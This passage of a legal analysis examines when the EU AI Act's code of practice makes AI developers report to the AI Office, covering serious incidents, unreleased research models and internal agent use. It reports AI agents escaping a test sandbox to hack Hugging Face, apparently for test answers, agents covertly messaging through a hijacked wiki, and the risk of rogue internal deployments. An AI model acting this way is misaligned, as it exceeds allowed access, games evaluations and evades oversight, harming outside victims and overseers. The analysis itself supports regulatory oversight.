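| 2 August | More staff get access | Nothing |
| 1 October | Release | Model Report, or an interim version |
| 22 October | 15 business days after release | Full Model Report, if the company delayed it |

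The company can go 165 days, from 19 April to 1 October, without sending the AI Office anything, a period that includes most of the training run and the first weeks of wider use by staff. If the company uses the extra time after release, the AI Office may first see the results of the 13 April baseline test 192 days after the company did.

There are decent reasons for this. Scores from a half-trained model are hard to interpret, and a spy could steal any extra copy of them. A supervisor with a small staff may also learn more from one careful report than from a stream of raw scores. These reasons are weaker for the few most important events. A one-page notice that a model has entered a new tier before its safeguards are ready would take the company very little work, and it would reach the AI Office while the Office could still use its power to demand more information.

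A company with an older model on the market may have to give the AI Office some information about its next model earlier. The reports on its most capable released models are due for an update every six months, and each update must describe in general terms how "more advanced models" may differ from the current ones. If the example company released its previous model on 1 December 2026, the update would be due by 1 June 2027, two months into the new run, and would have to mention the expected rise in hacking skills. However, the company can skip the update if the old model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report, even if it is developing a more advanced model.

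### What the Model Report adds at release

The Model Report is far more detailed than the Framework and partly makes up for the lack of earlier reporting. The company must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks and compare scores across model versions. This seems to include tests during training if they affected the company's view of the risks, as the June evaluation did. For each relevant evaluation, the AI Office receives at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. It can ask for more, which makes it harder for a company to present only flattering examples.

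Under Measure 7.2, the company must explain in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make them unacceptable. It must also explain its decision to proceed. In the example, this would include why it kept training on the isolated cluster in June, a choice that the AI Office can criticise by October but can no longer change.

Measure 7.1 is the code's main disclosure requirement on AI-assisted research. A signatory must describe how it has used the model and expects to use it, including in the "development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". If the example company used its new model in August and September to write training code or grade another model's outputs, it must say so in the report. It must also describe the versions it uses and how their safeguards differ, including any version with fewer restrictions that only staff can access.

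This disclosure works best for a model that the company both uses and releases. If a research model that the company keeps to itself helped develop the released model, the report on the released model must still describe how the company developed it, including the training method and data, and an honest description would probably mention the research model's help. But the duty to describe a model's role in developing others applies to the model that the report is about, and the company does not have to write a report about the research model. The company may cover several models in one Model Report if the risk work on one cannot be understood without the others, but the chapter does not require this.

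Under Measure 7.3, the company also outlines the techniques and assets it will use to develop the model further over the next six months, including any use of other AI models. It describes how future models may differ in capabilities and propensities, and what new safeguards it intends to add. Signatories recognise in recital (d) that the AI Office will treat such plans as subject to change. That is reasonable, since research plans often fail, but it means a company can depart from its outline without necessarily breaking a promise.

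Measure 7.5 requires the company to provide information that helps the AI Office understand whether the model's development, release or use has materially changed the "systemic risk landscape". One example is a scaling law, a regular relationship between an input such as compute and a model's performance, that suggests a new way to improve capabilities. Others are a much more efficient architecture, a technique that makes it easier to train a model across distant data centres, and written reasoning that humans find harder to follow. A company could discover any of these months before release. If the example company's researchers noticed in May that the model's reasoning was becoming harder to follow, the AI Office would learn of it in October, perhaps after other developers had run into the same problem.

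### The interim report

To make release easier, the Safety and Security chapter lets a signatory provide the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith and the signatory supplies an interim report without delay. The interim report contains only the reasons for proceeding and the changes in the risk landscape.

The interim report omits the model's role in developing other models, the evaluation results, the six-month plans and the outside evaluators' reports. For up to three weeks after release, the AI Office would have the company's argument that the model is safe but little of the evidence for it. The delay is short compared with the months before release, but the public is already using the model during it.

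The company may redact the Model Report only where national security laws it is subject to require this. The Framework has no such exception. The exception could matter for the large American signatories, whose tests for nuclear or biological risks may involve information that US law protects.

### What the public sees

Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish a summary of a Model Report if this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The summary must describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards in general terms. It can omit the report's account of the company's plans, its internal use of the model and its observations about the risk landscape. Companies may also remove sensitive commercial information, which probably covers much of that material. A company need not publish a summary if its model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model.

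Most of what signatories publish takes other forms. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) describes in general terms how the company has strengthened its safety, security and transparency in line with the EU framework. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, OpenAI also cites its testing before release, its system cards (public documents about a model's tests and safeguards) and its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The Model Report must specify the model's intended behaviour, and a signatory can do this by linking to a public document like the Model Spec. Anthropic's voluntary Risk Reports cover some of the same ground as a Model Report. Outsiders cannot work out from any of these documents what else the AI Office has received.

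### Deadlines for serious incidents

Commitment 9 is the one reporting duty that does not wait for release. Signatories promise to track, document and report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". The deadline for the initial report depends on what the model's involvement led to, directly or indirectly:

| Consequence | Initial report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
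| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyber-attacks and the exfiltration of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadlines are in calendar days, counted from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The company only has to suspect that its model is reasonably likely to have caused the harm, and doesn't need proof. The deadline for reporting a breach is shorter than for a death, probably because an attack can spread to other victims within days.

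The five-day rule covers models that copy themselves out of the company. The glossary defines exfiltration as access to or transfer of a model's weights "or associated assets" from secure storage, by the model itself or by an unauthorised actor. A model that opened the store containing its own weights could therefore meet the definition even if it copied nothing.

In the initial report, the company gives the incident's dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its involvement, the company's response, and any recommendations to the authorities. It also notes anything it doesn't yet know. It then updates the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. A final report with a root cause analysis is due within 60 days of the resolution. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents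 involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) dates the Commission's form for these reports to 4 November 2025. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a note from the law firm act legal, points out that the form has no clear field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

More seriously, Measure 9.2 requires a company to report when an incident began and ended, but not when the company learned of its model's involvement. Whether a report is on time depends on that date, so the AI Office may have to infer it from the chain of events or ask the company.

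It is also unclear what counts as a serious incident. Article 3(49) of the Act defines it as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads to one of the harms in the table, without mentioning cybersecurity breaches. Since the Act's definitions prevail over the code, a company could argue that it has to report a breach only if the breach also causes one of those harms, such as serious damage to property. I'd be surprised if the AI Office accepted this argument from a signatory, because the code sets a separate deadline for breaches, but a company that has not signed would have a better chance.

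A near miss is when a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Commitment 9 sets no deadline for reporting near misses, but the AI Office can learn about them indirectly, because a near miss may oblige a company to update its Framework or the Model Report of a released model. The final report on a serious incident must also mention patterns connected to the incident, such as data on earlier near misses.

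### The Hugging Face intrusion

The rules faced a difficult case in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills in an isolated environment, with some safeguards deliberately turned off, when the models escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, apparently to get the answers to the test. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, and OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its own models were responsible.

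Two models took part, one released and one unreleased. GPT-5.6 Sol was a released product available in Europe, as European Digital SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out. In July, OpenAI described the other as "an even more capable pre-release model", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). But in its August technical report, OpenAI called it an "internal-only research model" and attributed much of the activity to it.

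The word "pre-release" matters legally because it suggests that OpenAI meant to sell the model, in which case the Commission's approach would apply the duties during development. If an internal research model never reaches the market, it is disputed whether the code covers it.

Sol's involvement largely avoids that problem. The code requires a report if a model's involvement led to a serious breach even indirectly, so Sol did not have to be the main cause. OpenAI also can't rely on the tested version having had fewer safeguards than the one customers use, because the glossary's definition of a model generally includes such versions. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) also consider the incident reportable under the Act but warn that future ones may not be. If the research model had acted alone, the case for a duty to report would have been much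 weaker.

The intrusion fits the five-day category best. It was a cyber-attack on another company's working systems, and Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from it. These accounts show no serious disruption of critical infrastructure, which would have meant a two-day deadline. They also don't describe a model copying its own weights out of OpenAI.

The deadline for the initial report depends on when OpenAI realised that its models were involved. If it realised on 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed the incident, the report was due on 21 July, or sooner if it already knew. At the latest, OpenAI found out on the day of its own announcement, which would make the deadline 26 July. The duty to report already applied then, although the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August.

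OpenAI also described related activity before the intrusion. In May its agents communicated with one another in an unexpected way, and in early July agents caused an outage in an internal system. These events may well have been near misses. If so, they had no reporting deadline of their own, but they could have given OpenAI grounds to reassess its Framework. They would also belong in the final report if they are connected with the intrusion.

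### Did the EU learn of it from a blog post?

Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's rapporteurs for the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a corporate blog post. 高 reports that he also urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

Commission officials gave a different account on 31 July. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes one as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission bilaterally before the incidents became public. Anthropic had disclosed the day before that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests. If the official is right, the AI Office knew of OpenAI's role before 21 July, and Benifei's complaint is wrong about the Commission. It may still be true of Parliament and the public, since the code does not require anyone to inform them.

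It is less clear whether OpenAI filed a formal report. The official said the companies would provide more information and the Commission would see whether it needed to "follow up more formally", which suggests the contacts had been informal. A phone call within five days would warn the AI Office early, but the company would still have to submit the required information in an initial report to satisfy Measure 9.3.

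Benifei's broader criticism has held up better. In September he said that the AI Office should obtain access to models and evaluate them independently rather than "rely on corporate self-reporting", according to Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the AI Office came to consider the information the two companies had volunteered insufficient and sent them formal requests for information. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion independently, but when a model does something dangerous entirely inside its developer's network, there is no outside victim to report it.

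The code would still have produced more information than the American state laws that Arnold and Llerena examined, because a serious breach is enough to require a report under the code. In California, New York and Illinois, three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and Arnold and Llerena doubt that the intrusion meets every part of that test.

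### Incidents without harm

Two other OpenAI cases show that the duty is uncertain when there is little or no damage. In one, outside researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to exchange messages, in roughly 18,000 posts. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September 2026 and filed an incident report. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that nobody had demonstrated measurable harm, and that the Commission would not say when it received the report. The takeover happened in the spring, and OpenAI's leadership knew of it weeks before the company said anything publicly. If the five-day deadline applied, the report could easily have been late.

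A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, which involved RubyGems. The AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. A company that is unsure can always report, since signatories recognise that doing so is not an admission of wrongdoing. But a formal report also commits the company to a root-cause analysis and regular updates.

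Suppose that during a cybersecurity test with internet access, a signatory's model submits malicious code to an outside software project. The project's maintainer rejects the code, and no harm results.

Under the code, this would look like a near miss. The model attempted an attack on an outsider, but without a serious breach or another listed harm, the five-day deadline probably would not apply. If the company already had a Model Report for the model and the episode materially undermined the case for accepting the model's risks, the company would have to update the report within a "reasonable amount of time". It would then have another five business days to send the update.

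Such a case could be as informative to a supervisor as the Hugging Face one. The attempt is evidence of how the model behaves, and it is equally worrying whether or not the maintainer accepts the code. Arnold and Llerena argue that reporting should depend on what is most likely to change a government's understanding of the risks. By that test, the company should have to report the episode.

The main argument for requiring reports only when harm has occurred is that models often misbehave in tests. A duty to report each case within five days would overwhelm the AI Office and might discourage companies from testing hard. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could instead submit anonymised, aggregate reports at regular intervals. The code already mentions aggregate data on near misses, but only as part of a report on a serious incident, so a company with hundreds of near misses and no serious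 incident never has to send those figures under Commitment 9.

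## Models that are never released

Every duty in the code concerns a "model", so a company that keeps a powerful model for research owes these duties only if that model meets the definition of the term. The code's wording suggests that it often will, but the AI Act excludes some research models and takes precedence over the code.

### What the code means by a model

In the code, "model" means a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. The term generally covers a model's most advanced versions and those with few or no safeguards. Samwald and colleagues also include versions in wide use.

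The definition doesn't mention release. A company often hasn't yet released its most advanced version, and it would seldom sell a version without safeguards. Measure 3.5 gives the "helpful-only" version as an example of one without safeguards. It follows requests that the public version would refuse, and outside evaluators who monitor a released model must normally get access to it if it exists.

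The best textual argument for covering models that never reach the market comes from Measure 1.1, which requires a signatory to write its Framework taking into account the models it is "developing, making available on the market, and/or using". The "and/or" implies that the Framework must cover even a model that the signatory only develops or only uses.

However, this argument assumes that the research model counts as a "model". The glossary takes the term "general-purpose AI model" from the Act, so if the Act excludes a research model, the promise in Measure 1.1 doesn't apply to it. The words "developing" and "using" would still have a purpose, because they would cover models the company intends to release and internal versions of those it already sells.

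### What the Act leaves out

Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many kinds of system. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

For a model that the company later sells, this exception ends at release. It is less clear what happens if the model is never released, but the more natural reading is that the exception never ends. One could argue instead that the word "before" implies a later release, so the exception doesn't apply to such a model. But the rules would then be stricter for a model that nobody outside the company can buy than for one about to go on sale, which makes little sense.

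The exception in Recital 97 covers only models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping, so a model that also drafts contracts for the legal department would not qualify. Even without the exception, the Act's duties apply only if the company has placed the model on the market. The European Commission considers that a company has done this, even if it doesn't sell the model, when it uses the model for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. Recital 97 also treats a model as placed on the market once the company builds it into its own system and puts that system into service, which matters most for models that staff use in their work.

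The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that can only play chess or forecast the weather is not general-purpose, however much compute went into it. The Commission proposed a lower threshold in its consultation but raised it, partly because universities and research non-profits had trained several of the smaller models that it had looked at, and had done so only for research. It considered these models unrepresentative of those the Act should cover. It did not treat research models trained by companies the same way.

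A separate, stronger exemption in Article 2(6) takes AI systems and models, "including their output", out of the Act altogether if they were "specifically developed and put into service" solely for scientific research and development. The Act's duties probably don't apply to a model that a company has neither released nor used, so the company needs this exemption only once it starts using the model.

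### A narrow exemption for science

Pistillo reads Article 2(6) narrowly. He takes "specifically" to mean that the company made the model for science from the start, and "sole" to mean that the model has no other purpose. A general model that researchers happen to use would fail both conditions. Recital 25 supports this reading because it keeps other AI systems under the Act even if researchers use them in their work.

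The same recital also excludes "product-oriented" research, but only until the resulting system or model is on the market or in service. Pistillo infers that the Act distinguishes two kinds of research and permanently exempts only models made for the scientific kind. Since the Act defines neither kind, he turns to REACH, the EU's 2006 regulation on chemicals, which makes a similar distinction.

| | Scientific research | Product-oriented research |
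|---|---|---|
| Definition in REACH | Experiments, analysis or research under controlled conditions, with less than one tonne of a substance a year | Scientific development related to a product or to the further development of a substance |
| Typical scale | A laboratory | A pilot plant or full production |
| Pistillo's examples from AI | Models trained to show a failure; models built to study how neural networks compute | Training methods that fix flaws in current systems; ways to get more work out of the chips |

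From this, Pistillo derives two tests, the scale of the research and its purpose. "Model organisms" seem to pass both. These are models deliberately trained to have a flaw, much as biologists breed mice with a disease. In one experiment, researchers trained models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger, and checked whether safety training removed it. Pistillo also mentions models that OpenAI trained with an architecture similar to the outdated GPT-2. OpenAI forced most of the models' parameters to zero, which made their internal computations easier to disentangle.

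By contrast, Pistillo suggests that product-oriented research could include any scientific work related to improving or scaling AI capabilities. A model that a laboratory trains to automate its own AI research would then rarely qualify for the exemption, because the laboratory wants the results for its next product.

Pistillo has doubts about both tests. Scale doesn't reliably separate science from product development, because some scientific projects are also very large. The paper announcing the discovery of the Higgs boson at the Large Hadron Collider had about 3,000 authors. Purpose is hard to determine because general knowledge often ends up in products. For example, a research model might devise and test a new way for networks to learn, which the company then adopts for its next generation of commercial models. He also notes that "scientific research and development" may refer to scientific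 projects more broadly rather than to AI research.

The analogy with chemicals works better for purpose than for scale. A one-tonne limit makes sense for chemicals because a larger quantity of a substance can generally do more harm. The closest equivalent for AI is training compute. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is hard to describe as a laboratory sample, but a compute limit would also deny the exemption to a very large model built only to study proteins, which seems to be the kind of model Article 2(6) is meant to exempt.

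The research exemption in REACH is also narrower than the Act's. It lifts only some duties and restrictions, whereas Article 2(6) removes the model from the Act entirely. This difference favours a narrow reading of Article 2(6), because there is more reason to define an exemption carefully when it removes more duties.

### The case for a broader exemption

A company that wanted more freedom would rely on data protection law instead of chemicals law. Under Recital 159 of the General Data Protection Regulation, scientific research should be interpreted broadly to include technological development, applied research and privately funded research. Under that interpretation, a commercial AI laboratory does scientific research even when it hopes to profit. Pistillo cites Michèle Finck's article *In Search of the Lost Research Exemption* (2025) for parallels between the two laws.

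Recital 109 of the AI Act also helps the company. It exempts people who develop or use models for scientific research from the duties on general-purpose models, and it doesn't contain the words "specifically" or "sole". But as Pistillo notes, a recital can't override Article 2(6).

The comparison with data protection has a further weakness, which is that data protection law relaxes certain duties for research but still applies to it. A broad definition of scientific research therefore has less effect there. A broad definition would also leave hardly any product-oriented research for recital 25 to distinguish, since applied research and technological development would both count as science.

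Other scholars mostly point out how hard it is to determine the exemption's limits. Van Eecke and Regenhardt, whose 2024 commentary Pistillo quotes, observe that a project can have both scientific and practical applications, which casts doubt on whether the exemption applies. Hacker, Engel and Mauer argued in a 2023 paper on generative models that the exemption probably ends with a public release, because science is unlikely to be the release's only purpose. Neither point helps a company that keeps a model in-house and uses it partly for science and partly for its next product.

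The narrow reading seems better for research on AI itself, at least in a company that sells AI. The two readings usually lead to the same result for a model that a company builds and uses only to study physics or biology.

### Five kinds of unreleased model

How these rules apply to an unreleased model depends largely on its relation to the models the company sells. Under the Commission's one-model rule, everything a company develops from one large pre-training run counts as a single model. The table marks which answers depend on that rule and which are inferences from other parts of the law.

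| Unreleased model | Does the code apply? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint of a model later released | Yes, although the period before release is disputed | One-model rule |
| Version of a released model without safeguards | Yes | One-model rule, supported by the glossary |
| Large model from which the company distilled a released one | Probably | One-model rule, but its application to distillation is uncertain; otherwise inference from the Commission's test for internal processes |
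| Separately trained model, never released | Probably not, if the company uses it only for research | Inference from Articles 2(1) and 3(63) |
| Small model trained to show a failure | No, unless it is a modified copy of a model the code covers | Inference from the compute thresholds; the exception follows from the one-model rule |

Under the one-model rule, the early checkpoint that the example company saved on 21 May 2027 is the same model as the product it released on 1 October. Until the release, the company could rely on the exception in Article 3(63) or on Article 2(8), which raises the same dispute about research before release. Neither argument works after that, because the model is on the market. This changes little if the company only stores the checkpoint, since a weaker version adds little risk as long as nobody can steal it.

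A version without safeguards is the clearest case, because the glossary covers such versions almost by name. The company can't call the version a research model, even if only researchers use it, because the model it belongs to is already on the market. The same reasoning applies to a stronger version that the company never sells. Suppose the example company keeps training its model with reinforcement learning after October and lets only its own staff use the result. That version is the most advanced version of a released model, so the code applies to it in full.

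**The parent of a distilled model.** A company may train a large model that is too expensive to offer to customers, then use its outputs to train a smaller one for sale. This technique, called distillation, is one of those that led the Commission to define "model" broadly. If the smaller model counts as later development of the large one, the two are a single model, and the unreleased large model is its most advanced version.

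But the Commission's rules for counting compute support the opposite view, since they let a company leave out the compute used to train the parent. Suppose the parent took 3.6 × 10^25 operations and the smaller model another 5 × 10^24, including the compute to generate its training data. If they are one model, the total is presumably 4.1 × 10^25, about four times the threshold at which the law presumes systemic risk. If they are separate, the released model has only half the threshold amount, and the parent has never been on sale. The company might then owe no systemic-risk duties for either, unless the smaller model's capabilities matched those of the most advanced models.

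Whether a distilled model shares its parent's lifecycle may depend on how it was distilled. A company that shrinks the parent directly, for example by removing some of its layers and retraining the rest, is clearly continuing the same development. But a company that trains a new network from scratch on the parent's outputs has arguably started a new large pre-training run, with its own lifecycle.

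Even then, the Commission could make another argument, that the company placed the parent model on the market by using it to generate the training data. Generating the data is an internal process, and the company could hardly have made its product without it, so this use would meet the Commission's test for internal processes. The guidelines do not apply this test to distillation, so this is an inference, but it fits their wording well.

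The Commission can't rely on the one-model rule to cover a model if it comes from its own pre-training run, the company never sells it, and it contributes to no product. The company has not placed the model on the market, and Article 3(63) also excludes it if researchers only study it. Covering it would serve the code's purpose, since a separate model can be just as dangerous as a version of a released one. But the code can't make a company the provider of a model that the Act doesn't cover.

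Whether the code applies to an unreleased model can depend on which pre-training run it came from. The code applied to OpenAI's "internal-only research model", which took part in the intrusion at Hugging Face, if OpenAI developed it from the same run as one of its products, because that made it a version of the product. OpenAI could plausibly argue that the code did not apply if the model came from a separate run. Outsiders usually can't tell whether an internal model shares a run with a product.

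Few companies would exploit this gap, however, because it would mean paying for one of the largest training runs in the world and earning nothing from it. The obvious ways to earn money from the model are to sell it, distil it or use it, and the Commission could argue in each case that the model is on the market.

Suppose researchers train a model with 10^8 parameters on 10^10 tokens to show deception, so that they can study how it arises. By the usual approximation, this takes 6 × 10^18 operations, about 1/17,000 of the Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model. The code therefore doesn't apply, and the researchers don't need the exemption for science. Samwald and colleagues list such models, called model organisms, among the methods for evaluating a model, which suggests that they saw them as tools for assessing risk.

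But researchers often want to know whether a large model can fail in the same way, and the easiest approach is to fine-tune a copy of one. If the example company trains a copy of its released model to deceive users, the one-model rule makes that copy a version of the released model. This makes sense for security, because anyone who stole the copy would get nearly all the capabilities of the original. It makes less sense for the rest of the code, because a copy deliberately trained to deceive is poor evidence that the released model deceives anyone. The glossary allows for this difference, because "model" refers to the relevant versions "as the context requires".

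### The model that disproved Erdős's conjecture

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). This looks like an ideal case for a scientific exemption, since a theorem about points in a plane is far from being a product.

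Under Article 2(6), however, OpenAI would have to show that it had developed the model itself specifically for science and put it to no other use. On Pistillo's reading, a general reasoning model would fail that test even if researchers tried it on a famous problem in pure mathematics. A model that OpenAI had trained only to prove theorems would have a much better claim. If it could do nothing else competently, it would not be a general-purpose model, just as the chess program in the Commission's example is not.

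OpenAI might instead have put a general model into a system built only for mathematics. Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models", and Pistillo considers it an open question whether the exemption could then apply to one without the other. If it covered only the system, the general model would still need its own reason to be exempt.

Whether the code applies probably depends more on the model's relation to OpenAI's products than on the exemption. If the model shared a pre-training run with one that OpenAI sells in Europe, or later sells there, the Commission would regard it as a version of that model, and the code would apply. If OpenAI trained it separately and used it only for research, it probably falls outside the code because OpenAI never placed it on the market. Publishing the proof would not change this, because European mathematicians can use the result without having access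 to the model that found it.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview raised a different problem in spring 2026, because Anthropic withheld it from the public but gave it to selected technology and security companies. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, explains that the companies received it through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in software. CMS sees little doubt that Mythos would count as a model with systemic risk. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 22 of 32 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model.

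Supplying a model in the EU in the course of a commercial activity is enough to put it on the EU market, even if it is supplied free of charge. Anthropic's decision not to release the model publicly therefore doesn't settle whether it was on that market. The European Commission's examples include offering a model through a cloud service and copying it onto a customer's own computers, neither of which requires a public launch. Under the rule's wording, supplying the model to a single business customer in the EU could be enough.

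Location was therefore more important than the number of users. *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* (Landauro, 2026) reported on 17 April that Anthropic's cybersecurity models were not yet available in the EU. If no participant in Glasswing had access there, Anthropic had probably not yet placed the model on the EU market. But a large American participant may well have engineers in Europe. If it built Mythos into a scanning tool and put the tool into service in the EU, the Commission would consider the model placed on the EU market. Anthropic would be the model's provider unless it had clearly excluded use in the EU.

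CMS also asks whether the Act might apply if someone used a model blocked in the EU to hack European systems, because the Act covers some cases in which an AI system's output is used in the EU. But that rule concerns systems, while the code's duties concern models. CMS also thinks Anthropic could probably rely on the exclusion for research and testing before release. This seems doubtful for Glasswing itself, because the participants were looking for real flaws in real software, which is closer to using a finished tool than to developing one.

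Commission officials described the duties differently. According to Landauro, spokesman Thomas Regnier said that Anthropic, as a signatory, had to assess and mitigate risks from a service "that may or may not be offered in Europe". Taken literally, this would cover even a model Anthropic never intended to sell there. Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, was more cautious. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that Sioli told a parliamentary hearing on 6 May she hoped Anthropic would have taken all precautions to meet its commitments "if and when" it released Mythos to the general public.

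Regnier's remark is the strongest official support for applying the code to unreleased models, but it is only one sentence at a press briefing. It also fits the narrower view that the duties apply during development to a model a company intends to release, even if the company later decides not to release it in Europe.

The Commission could also have designated Mythos as a model with systemic risk, but The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* noted that the Commission had not done so. Designation would not have solved the main problem, because it concerns a general-purpose model's level of risk, not whether the model is on the EU market.

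ICT Business' *EU Pushes for Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* reported that Anthropic was then extending access to Mythos to another 150 companies in 15 countries. If even one of them used the model commercially in the EU, the argument that it was not on the market became very weak. On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would also join Glasswing. ENISA's access is a less certain example of placing the model on the market, since letting a public agency test a model is not obviously a commercial activity.

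The release of Fable 5 may have mattered more than any of this. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, describes Fable 5 as a version with guardrails that Anthropic released to the public after sharing Mythos with selected organisations. If Mythos Preview and Fable 5 came from the same pre-training run, they are one model under the Commission's rule. Anthropic would then have placed that model on the market when it first offered Fable 5 to European customers, and Mythos would have become the less restricted version of a released model.

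The same applies to the later Mythos 5 if it shares a pre-training run with Fable 5. TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that Mythos 5 has never been generally available, but under the one-model rule that would not exempt it from the code.

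## Use of models as agents inside the company

Companies use their unreleased models as agents, as well as studying them. An agent is a model that has tools, such as a command line, and carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. It may write software, run experiments or help to train its successor. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, calls this use "internal deployment" and considers automated AI research one of its most consequential forms.

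The code deals with a company's internal use of models as agents mainly through the word "use", which the glossary by Samwald and colleagues defines to include use by the signatory itself. The resulting duties are fairly light before release and heavier after it. If a company trains a model separately and never sells it, these duties apply only if internal use itself counts as placing the model on the market.

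### How long and how widely companies use their own models

Staff often get a new model weeks or months before customers do. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. Internal use can start before training ends. Anthropic gave its staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during late-stage training, and more employees adopted the model over time.

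METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives a broader estimate. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and confidential information about how the companies used them. Pistillo quotes METR's finding that the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones on average. This figure does not show how long staff had used any particular model.

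AI companies also use models widely in their own work. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, cite a statement by Dario Amodei that AI generated about 90% of the code written inside Anthropic. They point out that internal agents can have permissions no customer would get, such as permission to change experimental code, launch training runs and call on other AI systems. Google's coding agent AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini models, has improved the company's data centres, its chip designs and the training of those models.

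METR concluded that agents inside the four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It did not think the agents could make such a deployment highly robust, but it expected that to change substantially within months.

### Acceptable risk as a condition of use

Measure 4.2 requires a signatory to find the systemic risks acceptable before using a model, as well as before developing or releasing it. Where the code applies, a company must therefore make this finding before it puts a coding agent to work, just as it must before a product launch.

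Read literally, the condition is impossible to meet, because running a test is also a use of the model by the signatory. The company would have to find the risks acceptable before running the tests it needs to judge them. It is sensible to treat contained tests as part of the assessment and apply the condition to real work. But testing and real work overlap when staff try out an agent on the company's actual code. Kwon and Casper observe that a model may move gradually from experiment to routine reliance, without any moment that clearly counts as deployment. A careful company would decide whether the risks are acceptable before the agent first gets access to working systems, because it can do damage once it has that access.

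The decision must consider what the agent is allowed to do. The code's list of possible sources of risk includes access to tools and other AI models, computing power, the level of human oversight, and a tendency to collude with other AI systems. A model that poses an acceptable risk in a chat window may pose an unacceptable one if it has permission to start training runs. When one model helps to train another, the company must consider the risks of both, because the code lists autonomously creating or improving AI models as a possible cause of loss of control.

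Kwon and Casper worry that companies, which write their own criteria, will describe internal use as a lower-risk setting that needs weaker safeguards. But internal use may carry a higher risk of loss of control, because internal agents tend to have the most permissions and the fewest restrictions. Many companies use "helpful-only" versions of their models in their research.

If the risks are not acceptable, the company would have to restrict an agent that is already inside its network or add safeguards, since keeping the model off the market does not affect that agent. The examples in Measure 5.1 include monitoring a model's inputs and outputs, and techniques for "safe ecosystems of AI agents", such as model identification and special communication protocols. With model identification, the company could trace a suspicious change in its training code to the agent that made it.

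### Before release

A company does not have to complete a full assessment before its staff start using a model, so the decision about internal use may rest on lighter-touch evaluations. The trigger points in the Framework determine when these evaluations take place. For agents, trigger points based on affordances probably matter more than those based on the number of users.

In the running example, more staff get access to the new model on 2 August 2027. Suppose that on 16 August the company also lets the model launch experiments on the training cluster without approval. The second change is probably riskier, although it gives nobody new access. If the Framework defines trigger points only by user access, the company must run a test for the first change but not for the second. The code allows companies to base trigger points on affordances but does not require it, though a company that plans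 to use agents would struggle to justify leaving affordances out.

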